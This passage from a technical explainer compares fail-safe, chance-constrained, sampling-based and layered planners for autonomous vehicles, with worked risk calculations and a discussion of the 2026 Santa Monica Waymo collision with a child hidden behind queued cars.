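| Emergency | Fail-safe only | Stays behind | 42,800 |
| Emergency | Combined | Breaks off, overtakes later | 33,400 |

In the regular scenario, the combined planner always found a backup, so it drove exactly as the chance-constrained planner would have alone. Its cost differs hugely from the fail-safe planner's because following a car 7 m/s slower than the desired speed costs 490 per step, which adds up to 40,300 over about 16 seconds.

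The comparison understates how well worst-case planning can perform. The fail-safe problem constrains the ego vehicle to stay behind any car in its own lane, so the planner doesn't search for a way to overtake, even when overtaking would be safe.

In the emergency scenario, the chance-constrained planner starts to change lanes because it considers a collision with the swerving car unlikely. That car keeps coming, the car ahead slows down, and the planner can no longer find an acceptable plan, so the vehicle crashes. The combined planner starts the same lane change. When it can no longer find an efficient trajectory, it follows fail-safe trajectories for five steps and returns to the right-hand lane. Two seconds after the first failure, it finds an efficient plan to overtake but no fail-safe trajectory to go with it, so it follows the stored fail-safe trajectory instead. It overtakes once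 the other car is far enough away.

Brüdigam and colleagues chose these events so that the chance-constrained planner would crash. They note that it usually doesn't crash, even when other cars behave in very unlikely ways, because replanning resolves most conflicts in time. The scenario therefore shows that a backup can prevent a crash, but not how often it would. They also ran 1,000 simulations of 25 seconds each with random starting positions and had no collisions. However, the other cars never changed speed or lane in those runs, so the backup was rarely needed.

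### When the answer comes late

In the regular scenario, solving the two problems took 0.11 and 0.15 seconds on average, a total of 0.26 seconds, which is longer than the 0.2-second step. In the emergency scenario, the total was 0.37 seconds. A computer can't solve the two problems at the same time, because the second starts from the result of the first.

Brüdigam and colleagues would treat a late answer as if the planner had found no fail-safe trajectory, so the vehicle would follow its stored backup. This would preserve the guarantee but make driving less efficient. If every answer came late, the vehicle would follow its backup to the end and brake to a stop on the highway.

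*Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) showed that worst-case planning can be fast enough for a real car. Its planner solves one problem instead of two, computing a five-second trajectory that avoids every position pedestrians could reach on the way and ends with the car at a standstill. The car doesn't have to stop if a later plan lets it continue safely.

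On a closed track, a Volvo XC90 turned left across two pedestrian crossings. It stopped for a pedestrian at the first and passed the second before another pedestrian could get there. The planner solved up to three versions of the problem in parallel, one for each choice of whom to let pass. Each version took at most 40 milliseconds to solve, which fit within the 50-millisecond step.

The pedestrians were simulated, and the car had no computer vision, so it located itself by GPS. The test shows that the computation is fast enough and that the car can follow the plans, but not that the car can detect real pedestrians or that they stay within the predicted sets.

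### What the guarantee covers

Batkovic and colleagues argue that worldwide use of self-driving cars requires proof that the cars can avoid collisions in any possible traffic situation. A planner that permits a small probability of collision does not meet this standard. Brüdigam adds that a suitable risk limit is hard to choose, and that an optimiser may use up the permitted risk even when a much safer plan would perform almost as well. The truck's risk-budget planner did this in simulation.

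Supporters also defend the assumptions. Brüdigam and colleagues say that no prediction can reliably account for drivers who break the traffic rules. Batkovic and colleagues point out that human drivers also plan so that they can stop in an emergency, and that a parked car is not responsible if someone hits it. On this view, the guarantee covers only collisions for which the vehicle would be to blame. It does not cover a rear-end crash after sudden braking, because the traffic rules require the driver behind to keep clear.

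Real drivers break these rules. Some cross two lanes at once to reach an exit, and some reverse after missing one. The numerical limits are also tight. The Munich study assumes that other cars accelerate sideways at no more than 0.4 m/s², so a complete lane change takes at least 5.9 seconds. A driver who swerves around an obstacle can be much quicker. The study also assumes that sensors never misjudge a car's position along the road by more than 25 centimetres. It models these errors as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, cut off at 25. Without the cutoff, about 62% of measurements would be off by more than 25 centimetres.

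The worst-case guarantee applies only when all its assumptions are true. If other drivers break one of the rules in one encounter out of 10,000, for example, the guarantee applies in 99.99% of encounters. It is therefore also a probabilistic guarantee, but nobody has measured the probability.

Wider sets would cover more behaviour but leave less room to drive. With a sideways acceleration limit of 4 m/s² and no rule against crossing two lanes, a car in the centre lane could be anywhere across the three-lane highway within two seconds. Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, call the rapid growth of reachable sets a major disadvantage because it causes defensive driving. Brüdigam notes that if the planner knew no bound on what others might do, the vehicle could not move until everyone else was far enough away.

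### Minimising the risk when no plan is safe

A vehicle still has to act when someone breaks the rules and no safe trajectory is left. For such situations, Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control*, propose a planner without a risk limit. It first finds the actions with the lowest probability of violating the safety constraint, then chooses the one among them that best serves other goals, such as speed or comfort.

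Their method considers this probability only one step ahead, which is too short for a car. In a model where the planner controls acceleration, the first action changes the speed at once but the position only a step later. Fink, Brüdigam and colleagues therefore extended the method to several steps in *Constraint Violation Probability Minimization for Norm-Constrained Linear Model Predictive Control*.

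Suppose a pedestrian can deviate from the predicted path by at most $w_{\max}$ per step, and the car has to stay at least a distance $c$ away. At step $j$, the risk is zero if the predicted distance is at least

$$c + j\,w_{\max}$$

With $c$ at 3 metres and $w_{\max}$ at 0.2 metres, the car needs a predicted distance of 3.2 metres after one step and 5 metres after ten. There are three cases:

1. Every possible plan keeps this distance at all steps. The planner simply chooses the most efficient one.
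2. No plan keeps it at all steps. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest risk.
3. Some plans keep it and others don't. The planner chooses the most efficient of the safe ones.

In a simulation, a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. The planner switches from the first case to the second, and the car brakes and steers away as hard as its limits allow. After 0.7 seconds, a plan without risk exists again, and the car passes behind the pedestrian. The planner uses a horizon of ten steps, or one second. With fewer than four steps, the car hits the pedestrian.

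The method is not ready for a real emergency. One evaluation took 0.261 seconds on average, although the planner was supposed to choose a new action every 0.1 seconds. In the second case, the planner also maximises the sum of the squared predicted distances to the pedestrian, because minimising the probability itself would be too slow. This sum can favour the wrong plan. Predicted distances of 1 and 5 metres at two steps give a sum of 26, while 3.5 metres at both gives 24.5, so the planner would choose the first plan even though it comes far too close to the pedestrian.

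Brüdigam's thesis proposes minimising the risk when the backup planner's assumptions no longer hold. The vehicle would have to notice that they no longer hold in time to switch methods. This is easy if another car visibly crosses two lanes, but hard if a sensor has misjudged the car's distance.

### One first action, several continuations

The Munich planner chooses an efficient action, then checks for a backup. Suppose the efficient plan is to hold the current speed, but a backup exists only if the vehicle starts braking at 1 m/s² or more. The planner rejects the efficient action and follows its stored backup, which may brake much harder. Brüdigam and colleagues warn that the vehicle can start to alternate between the efficient plan and the backup, and they recommend making the efficient plan less aggressive.

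Contingency planning avoids this by computing the alternatives together. In its basic form, the planner optimises two trajectories that share their first action, one for what will probably happen and one for the worst case. In this example it would brake gently, because that is the most efficient first action that leaves both trajectories possible.

The planner by Taş and colleagues has a longer shared section, followed by separate continuations for different manoeuvres. At a junction, the vehicle might approach at a moderate speed and decide later whether to cross before or after another car. The planner weights the continuations by how preferable each manoeuvre is, so when neither is clearly better, the shared section is a compromise. It must also keep an emergency stop possible, but under a chance constraint rather than in every case that the rules allow. In road tests and simulations,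 Taş and colleagues found that the vehicle interacted better with others and drove more comfortably than with a planner that commits to one manoeuvre.

The shared action makes the ride smoother, but it doesn't by itself guarantee an acceptable plan at the next step. Batkovic and colleagues point out that the basic two-trajectory method has no proof of recursive feasibility for driving. A contingency planner could store its last worst-case trajectory, as the Munich planner does, provided that this trajectory ends in a safe state and accounts for everything other drivers may do.

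## Sampling-based search with a separate safety check

Exact risk calculations only work for small problems. Li's planner needed minutes for 26,325 states, and the MIT planner could look only two actions ahead. A busy junction has far more possible states than a computer can check one by one, so many planners estimate rewards and risks from random samples. Sampling makes large problems manageable, but it can miss the rare events that a strict risk limit is meant to control.

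### Searching with samples

Each sample, or particle, is a complete guess at the true state. At the invented junction, one particle might describe an oncoming car 30 metres away at 8 m/s with an aggressive driver. With a belief of 0.985 that the driver is yielding, about 9,850 of 10,000 particles have a yielding driver. A simulator moves each particle forward, so the planner doesn't need a table of transition probabilities.

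Monte Carlo tree search uses these particles to build a tree of actions and observations. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a particle at random from the current belief.
2. Follow the tree downwards. At each point $h$, choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

3. At the edge of the tree, add a new branch and simulate the rest of the horizon with simple or random actions.
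4. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path.

Here $V(h,a)$ is the average reward so far from taking action $a$ at this point, $N(h)$ is the number of visits to this point, and $N(h,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ there. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly.

Sheng, Parker and Feng run 40,000 such simulations for each decision in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023). The computation required depends mainly on the number and length of the simulations, so the search can handle problems with over a million states. But the search maximises average reward, so the designer has to add the safety constraint separately.

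### Adding a constraint to the search

One method puts a price $\lambda$ on safety cost. The search ranks actions by $Q - \lambda Q_C$, where $Q$ is the estimated reward and $Q_C$ the estimated cost, and adjusts the price as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(Q_C - \hat c)\big)$$

The penalty weight on risk increases when the preferred action's estimated risk exceeds the budget $\hat c$ and decreases when that estimate is below $\hat c$. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much the weight changes each time.

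Adjusting the penalty during the search runs into the same problem as fixing it in advance. In the earlier example with three plans, going at once scores best when the penalty is below 500, but it breaks the limit, so the penalty rises. Above 500, waiting scores best, and the penalty falls again. The planner can still pick creeping forward, the best plan within the limit, if at the end it chooses the highest-reward action whose estimated risk is within the limit, but the search will have concentrated on the other two plans. Zhitnikov and Indelman also point out that methods that adjust a penalty do not ensure that the constraint is met until the search has converged, and a car may have to act sooner.

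Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, keep the penalty on constraint violations but search over whole manoeuvres instead of single actions, which makes the search tree much smaller. With nine actions and two possible observations per step, eight steps produce about 11 billion sequences of actions and observations. If each choice is instead a four-step manoeuvre, with the same branching, there are 324.

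Each manoeuvre has its own low-level controller, and the search passes it whatever remains of the cost budget. Jamgochian and colleagues prove that if every manoeuvre keeps its expected cost within the budget it receives, the whole plan meets the limit, even if the search stops early. In one test, a robot had to locate itself and then reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. Over 100 simulations, the new method earned an average reward of 68.6 at a cost of 0.027, against a budget of 0.1. The two ordinary price-based searches earned 5.9 and −9.2. The budget limits an expected cost, not a probability. Someone also has to design manoeuvres that keep to it, which for a car means solving much of the safety problem in advance.

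Another approach is to forbid dangerous actions outright. Before the vehicle sets off, Sheng and colleagues compute which sets of possible states are safe, meaning that some policy is certain to reach the goal from them without entering an unsafe state. During planning, a shield blocks any action that could lead out of these sets. To speed up the computation, they divide a large map into rooms and compute a shield for each.

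In their largest refuelling task, a robot has to cross a 12-by-12 grid without hitting obstacles or running out of energy. Without a shield, the robot was in an unsafe state 192 times per run on average, and with one it never was. The rewards listed for this task include no penalty for hitting an obstacle, so little in them steered the unshielded planner away from obstacles. The average reward was −248 when the shield blocked unsafe actions only at the next step, and 934 when it also blocked them inside the simulated futures. This supports Zhitnikov and Indelman's case for pruning unsafe actions throughout the search tree.

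This kind of shield requires a zero probability of failure, so, like a worst-case planner, it would never allow a crossing at the junction. Sheng and colleagues also warn that the shield can allow a dangerous action if the particles miss an unsafe state.

### Separate layers for safety and progress

A single search has to use one time step for everything, and Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, argue that this suits neither safety nor performance. With short steps, the vehicle can react quickly but cannot look far ahead. With long steps, it can plan to gather information but reacts too late. Their controller, from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, divides the work among three layers:

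- A reference controller steers towards the goal as if the average of the particles were the true state.
- An information controller changes this command, if necessary, so that the robot learns where it is.
- A safety filter makes the smallest further change that keeps enough of the particles out of the unsafe region.

The second and third layers each use a certificate, a function whose value shows that the controller is working as intended. The information controller uses a Lyapunov function $W$ of the belief, which is positive while the robot is too uncertain about its position and at most zero once the uncertainty is small enough. The controller must choose a command for which the expected value of $W$ after the next measurement is at most $c$ times its current value, with $c$ below 1. Among the commands that meet this condition, it chooses the one closest to the reference command, so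 the robot gathers information on its way to the goal when it can.

Nobody can write such a function by hand for thousands of particles, so Vahs and colleagues train a neural network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls as uncertainty grows. They prove that the exact solution of this learning problem has the required properties, within certain bounds, but the network only approximates that solution. In a test with two particles, the required decrease held for 98% of the sampled beliefs, and the robot still ended every simulated run well localised.

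The safety filter uses a barrier function. For a known state, let $h$ be the safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. The barrier function $1/h$ grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, and the filter permits only commands that limit this growth. The robot can move quickly when far from the obstacle but must slow down as it gets closer.

When the state is uncertain, the filter ranks the particles by their smallest margin since the last measurement and protects only those with the largest of these margins. It calculates how many to protect from the risk limit $\bar\delta$, using the rank formula of conformal prediction with particles in place of recorded errors. With 8,000 particles and a 10% limit, the filter has to protect 7,201 and can ignore the 799 in the most danger. At the junction, particles with an aggressive driver make up only 1.5% of the belief after two sightings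 of braking, so a 5% limit would let the filter ignore all of them.

### What the certificate assumes

Vahs and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe between two measurements with probability at least $1-\bar\delta$, provided that the filter can always find an acceptable command. They make three further assumptions:

1. After each measurement, the particles are independent samples from the true belief. This becomes accurate only as their number grows.
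2. The barrier function would keep the robot safe if its state were known.
3. A new measurement never turns a belief that meets the risk limit into one that breaks it.

The third assumption is doubtful in traffic. A measurement leaves the estimated risk unchanged when averaged over everything the vehicle might observe. So if some observations lower the estimate, others must raise it, and the assumption holds only if the estimate starts far enough below the limit. Vahs and colleagues never saw the assumption fail in their tests, where the robot was uncertain about its own position and the obstacles stood still. At the junction, it fails when the other car stops braking while the ego vehicle is halfway across.

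If the risk in each interval between measurements is limited to $\bar\delta$, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over $M$ intervals is $(1-\bar\delta)^M$. At five measurements a second, ten seconds contain 50 intervals, so a 1% limit on each guarantees only a 60.5% chance of staying safe. To guarantee 99%, the limit has to be about 0.02% per interval. The correct conversion from an overall risk limit $\delta$ to a limit per interval is $1-(1-\delta)^{1/M}$. The paper prints it as $1-\delta^{1/M}$, which would allow 8.8% per interval and guarantee only a 1% chance of staying safe.

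### Tests of the layered controller

In the first simulation, a robot moves along a line. It starts anywhere between −10 and 10 and has to reach the middle without crossing 10, but its sensor works best right at that boundary. In the second, it moves in a plane and measures only its distance to an antenna. Each controller had 100 runs per task. The tree search in this table is one of the two price-based methods that Jamgochian and colleagues also used for comparison:

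| Controller | Line: reached goal | Line: stayed safe | Line: both | Antenna: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 1 s steps | 90% | 35% | 35% | – |
| Tree search, 0.1 s steps | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Reference only | 51% | 100% | 51% | 33% |
| Reference and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% |
| Reference and information | 100% | 3% | 3% | 40% |
| All three layers | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% |

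Vahs and colleagues argue that shorter steps made the tree search safer but less likely to reach the goal. The layers also depend on each other. Without the filter, the robot nearly always crossed the boundary to get better measurements. With the filter but no information controller, it usually got stuck in the antenna task because it never gathered enough information to move safely.

The comparison with tree search is less convincing. The tree searches solved a different problem, which used distances as rewards and costs and limited the expected cost. Vahs and colleagues also did not test a tree search followed by their own safety filter, or a search over manoeuvres, which had already done much better than ordinary search on a similar task. The results show that the three layers work well together, but do not rule out replacing the first two with a search.

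Separate layers can also block each other. In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. In one run, the reference controller steered it towards the goal while the filter held it back, and it stood still until time ran out. The remedy is to switch to the fastest way of gathering information if the robot has learned nothing for a second. This got the robot moving again, but it comes with no guarantee, and a car that stops for a second in the middle of a junction may already be in danger.

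The team also tested the controller on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate a spacecraft. The platform found its position from impacts with the walls and got its speed from a motion-capture system with added noise. With 8,000 particles, the filter ran 50 times a second and the information controller ten times. In one run, the platform bumped into the top wall, passed through a narrow corridor and bumped into a wall again before reaching its goal. The test shows that the method is fast enough for a real machine, but it involved no moving obstacles, and the paper describes too few runs to give a reliable failure rate.

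Zhitnikov and Indelman object more generally that controllers of this type suit narrow tasks, such as reaching a goal or following a path, and require equations of motion that are linear in the control command. A tree search works with any simulator and any reward.

### What a failure-free sample proves

Suppose a planner simulates a plan $n$ times and sees no collision. If the true risk is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

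$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The planner needs about 300 simulations without a collision to support a 1% limit, and about three million to support a limit of one in a million. It needs that many for each plan it approves.

Even these numbers are optimistic. A plan with a true risk of 0.5% is well within a 1% limit, but it gets through 300 simulations without a collision only 22% of the time. Otherwise, the planner would have to reject it or run many more simulations. Comparing plans creates the opposite problem, because if a planner tests 20 plans that each have a true risk of 1%, about one will pass by luck, and the planner may well choose it. A search that compares thousands of branches and keeps the best is especially prone to this error, so it should check its final choice with new samples.

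The conformal rule in the layered controller needs only about a third as many samples, because its guarantee holds on average across random draws of the samples. With 8,000 particles, the lowest limit the filter can support is about 0.012%.

### Making rare events less rare

Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and gives each one less weight. Suppose one driver in 100,000 runs a red light, and crossing in front of such a driver ends in a collision 10% of the time. The risk from these drivers is one in a million. If the planner draws 1,000 samples and makes half of them red-light runners, about 50 samples end in a collision. Each has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is also one in a million.

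A thousand samples can therefore replace millions, but only for a danger that the designer has anticipated and whose frequency is known. The other 500 samples contain ordinary drivers. If none of these samples ends in a collision, the risk from that group could still be as high as 0.6% under the 3/n rule.

Vec-QMDP, a driving planner from Jin and colleagues in February 2026, represents the future with 64 sampled scenarios. More than half the time, none of them includes a given manoeuvre that has a 1% probability. After the search, the planner therefore uses importance sampling to draw new scenarios in which road users whose paths may cross the car's are more likely to do something hazardous. It uses these scenarios to choose the final trajectory by weighted average reward, not to check a risk limit.

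Another way to avoid running millions of simulations during the drive is to learn to estimate the failure probability beforehand. ConstrainedZero trains a neural network on simulated cases, and the planner uses the network's estimates. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the network's error is unknown if real traffic differs from the training data. A network that is accurate enough may also be slow.

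Their anytime search solves the problem of interruption by pruning unsafe actions as it builds the tree, so it can stop at any moment. For one version of the algorithm, they prove that the probability of a wrong result falls exponentially as the search continues. The 3/n bound still applies, because an event that appears in no sample cannot cause the search to prune a branch.

### A higher price for the worst cases

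*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, September 2026) proposes a change that works with existing searches. The planner uses the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of an action's cost, which here is the average cost over the worst part of the belief, for example the worst 10%, instead of the average over the whole belief.

At the junction, let a collision cost 100 and treat the whole crossing as one action. The expected cost is 14.26 against an aggressive driver and 0.30 against a yielding one:

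| Sightings of braking | Average cost | Average over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.28 | 14.26 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 14.26 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 2.45 |

After one sighting, aggressive drivers still make up 11% of the belief, so they account for all of the worst tenth and the tail cost is unchanged. It drops sharply after the second sighting.

Pariente and Indelman tested the method on four simulated tasks with 500 runs each. In a pursuit task, each step in a danger zone gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 90 with probability 0.1. The average reward was zero, so an ordinary planner had no reason to avoid the zone. That planner spent 4.03 steps per run in the zone, compared with 0.04 when the tail cost was added. Adding the tail cost can also make a robot too cautious. In a task that required pushing an object past an obstacle, it reduced collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run,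 but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 64% to 33%.

The method minimises tail cost but sets no upper limit on it, so a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh a high tail cost. It also adds up the costs of separate steps and does not control the tail of the total, as Pariente and Indelman acknowledge. The number of particles needed for their accuracy guarantee grows roughly with the square of $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the belief that counts as the tail. Going from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% would take about 10,000 times as many. The experiments used 200 particles, fewer than the theory requires even for the worst 10%.

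### How fast search has become

Vec-QMDP shows that computing time is much less of an obstacle than it was. On nuPlan, a benchmark of 15-second simulations based on recorded traffic, it matched the driving scores of the best other planners with 9 milliseconds of planning and reached its own best scores with 14. Two earlier POMDP planners took 503 and 259 milliseconds with the same 64 scenarios. Jin and colleagues achieve this speed by arranging the data so that an ordinary processor can simulate eight scenarios at once on each of eight threads. Predicting the other road users' paths takes longer than planning and brings the total to 65 milliseconds. These times come from a server processor, and the team expects a car's computer to be about 2.2 times slower.

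In Vec-QMDP, safety is a term in the reward, and plans do not have to meet a risk limit. On 272 difficult scenes, the planner scored 96.76 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault. The missing points are equivalent to about nine scenes with a score of zero, although the other road users in this test followed recorded paths and could not react to the car. HyP-DESPOT, a planner with a similar search, scored 96.32.

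Some of the time saved could be used to check the final plan separately. Finding no collisions in 64 scenarios rules out only risks above about 5%. Testing an eight-second plan against a 1% limit takes 300 simulations, or 1,200 two-second steps. Vec-QMDP simulates about 1,680 of these steps per millisecond, so it could finish the test in under a millisecond. A limit of one in a million would take 12 million steps, or about seven seconds for each plan.

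## Pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles

When a pedestrian may be behind a parked vehicle, the hidden state is whether anyone is there. Simulations can easily leave this person out, because the sensors detect nothing there and the planner has no object to track. Running more simulations improves the risk estimate only if some of them include the pedestrian.

### The collision in Santa Monica

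On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a driverless Waymo car with no passengers struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), are the fullest official account. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed the road quickly, emerging from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, when she had almost crossed its path from the left. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

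Waymo itself reported the impact speed. According to its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Its crash report to the regulator, reproduced in *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives 6 mph.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the investigation concerns whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The resume describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB, citing video, places it in the queue. A planner that allows for pedestrians only between parked cars would ignore gaps in a queue. Both federal investigations were still open in June, according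 to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). None of these accounts explains how Waymo's software represents people hidden from its sensors.

The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, which is possible but doesn't follow from the published figures. If the car took half a second to react and then braked at 7 m/s², it was about 7.4 metres from the point of impact when the girl came into view, and 4.8 metres past the end of the 15 mph zone. It could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph over those 4.8 metres by accelerating at only 1.3 m/s².

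Still, a difference of 2 mph could have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car that began braking at the same point at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl, whatever the braking rate. (The published speeds are rounded, so this is a close estimate and not a reconstruction.)

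### What the comparison with a human driver measures

Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed NIEON model (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the model's response times are statistically fitted to those of human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict arose. The faster the conflict develops, the faster the model driver responds. Waymo can also shift all the response times up or down, which is similar to choosing a slower or quicker part of the population.

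Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph and 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. So if the human and the software brake equally hard, a human who starts braking 0.3 seconds later would still be going 14 mph at the point where the software has slowed to 6 mph.

That advantage is believable, but the comparison places the human in the same situation, presumably at the same speed. It doesn't show whether a careful driver would have passed a line of cars outside a school at 17 mph, which is closer to NHTSA's question. Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model developed with Delft University of Technology that also covers how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids getting into a conflict. The announcement gives no new figure for Santa Monica.

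Some earlier Waymo collisions also involved hidden road users. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* lists three from 2023 and 2024, involving a car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck and a turning vehicle behind an SUV. All three caused only minor injuries.

### Representing someone who may not be there

A planner can lose track of even a person it has already seen. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a learned driving system that stops tracking a road user who disappears behind another vehicle, then plans a path through the spot that road user is about to reach. The paper's own system keeps a hypothesis about the hidden road user and leaves more room. But this helps only with people the car has already seen, and the girl in Santa Monica had just got out of a car.

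The simplest way to represent an unseen pedestrian is a state with two values, crossing or not crossing. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) does this for a crosswalk on the Stanford campus with a large vehicle parked in front of it. The POMDP's state also includes the car's speed, in steps of 1 m/s, and its position along a 60-metre path, in steps of half a metre, which gives roughly 2,700 states. The action is a percentage of the desired speed, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The observations are whether the car detects a pedestrian and how much of the road ahead it cannot see. The reward is 100 for finishing the path, −50 for failing to yield, and −5 for driving faster than 6 m/s when the car sees no pedestrian.

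Thornton compared this POMDP planner with a simple rule that slows the car in proportion to the hidden area. With a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the car following the rule slowed, sped up again as the view opened, and narrowly missed the pedestrian. With the POMDP planner, the car slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck behind the parked vehicle, because the steering controller's look-ahead distance is shorter at low speed and it could no longer find a path around the vehicle. Thornton calls the planner too conservative and wants a better observation model. These results come from single simulations, so they don't measure collision rates.

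The planner also did not count a better view as a benefit when choosing actions. Like Jin and colleagues, Thornton used an approximation that assigns no value to gathering information. Thornton considered it suitable on the grounds that the actions gather none, even though driving forward reveals the crosswalk.

Later planners work out what the car will be able to see. Zhang (2024), in *Efficient and Anticipatory Behavior Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, uses phantom road users, which are assumed people and vehicles in places the sensors cannot reach. The planner creates phantom pedestrians as follows:

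1. It calculates the visible area from the range of the sensors and the obstacles in the way.
2. It searches the map along the route for hidden areas where people are likely to appear, such as crosswalks and bus stops.
3. It places a phantom at the edge of the visible area, with a path across the road. The phantom is infinitely long, so a single one can represent any number of people.
4. It gives the phantom a probability of stepping out at each simulated step.

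That probability has two parts:

$$p = \min\left(K\,\frac{D-d}{D} + \frac{\Delta s}{L},\ 1\right)$$

The first part depends on the phantom's distance $d$ from the crosswalk or bus stop. It equals $K$ when $d$ is zero and falls linearly to zero at a distance $D$. The second part depends on how much hidden path the car's next step reveals. With one person expected per $L$ metres of hidden path, revealing $\Delta s$ metres has a $\Delta s / L$ chance of revealing someone. For example, if $K$ is 5%, $D$ is 20 metres and $d$ is 5 metres, the first part is 3.75%. If $L$ is 50 metres, revealing 1 metre adds 2 percentage points, for a total of 5.75%.

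In the simulated future, a phantom either steps out and walks at 1.25 m/s, or moves back to the new edge of the visible area.

Zhang tested the probabilistic planner at a crosswalk behind a parked car, where two pedestrians were about to cross. The vehicle slowed down, crept forward until they appeared, and stopped to let them pass. A worst-case version of the planner, which assumed someone would always step out, never got past the parked car. At a bus stop, where a passenger walked out in front of a bus, the probabilistic planner again got through and the worst-case version froze. Zhang reports no collision rates for either test.

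The design depends on a catalogue of risky places. The girl in Santa Monica crossed in the middle of a block, between two cars in a queue. If the catalogue contains only crosswalks, bus stops and intersections, the planner won't place a phantom pedestrian in that gap. A phantom walking at 1.25 m/s would also leave the car much more time to react than a running child does.

### Keeping the belief alive

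The planner's belief that someone is hidden can fall too quickly. Suppose it starts with a 10% belief that there is a hidden pedestrian who, if present, steps out with probability 0.5 each second. After three seconds in which nobody appears, Bayes' rule reduces the belief to 1.4%. This is correct if pedestrians step out at random, but a child may be standing still behind a parked van and start to run only when the car is close.

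*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), from Tongji University in Shanghai, describes a POMDP planner that accounts for pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles. Each particle is a hypothesis about whether a pedestrian exists, where the person started and how the person is moving. If a particle predicts that the pedestrian should be visible by now, but the car sees nobody and still cannot see the starting point, the planner moves the imagined pedestrian back to the start. The particle keeps its weight, so the estimated probability of a hidden pedestrian does not fall until the car has seen behind the obstacle.

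When the planner tests a plan, it also makes a small share of the particles behave abnormally, so an imagined pedestrian may suddenly run, turn back or freeze. Chen and colleagues report significantly fewer collisions in simulation than with reactive, rule-based and reinforcement-learning planners. However, the abnormal behaviour changes only what an imagined pedestrian does, not the probability that one exists. If 0.5% of the particles contain a pedestrian, making some of those pedestrians run barely changes the average. The added cases also have no measured frequency, so the planner can't use the result as an estimate of the true risk.

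### The speed that a worst-case rule allows

A worst-case rule ignores how likely a pedestrian is and requires the car to be able to stop. If someone steps out at a distance $d$, and the car reacts after $\tau$ seconds and brakes at $a$, it stops in time if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \le a\left(\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - \tau\right)$$

A vehicle that brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.5-second delay can stop within 6 metres only if it is travelling at 6.3 m/s (14 mph) or less. The limit is 3.9 m/s for 3 metres and 1.6 m/s for 1 metre.

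The rule has to hold at every moment, so the permitted speed falls towards zero as the car approaches the gap. The car can get past only if a pedestrian needs some time $T$ to walk from the edge of the parked vehicle into its path. If the car is closer than $vT$ when the pedestrian appears, it passes first. If it is further away, it has to stop. The hardest case is a pedestrian who appears when the car is exactly $vT$ away, and the car can handle this if

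$$v \le 2a(T - \tau)$$

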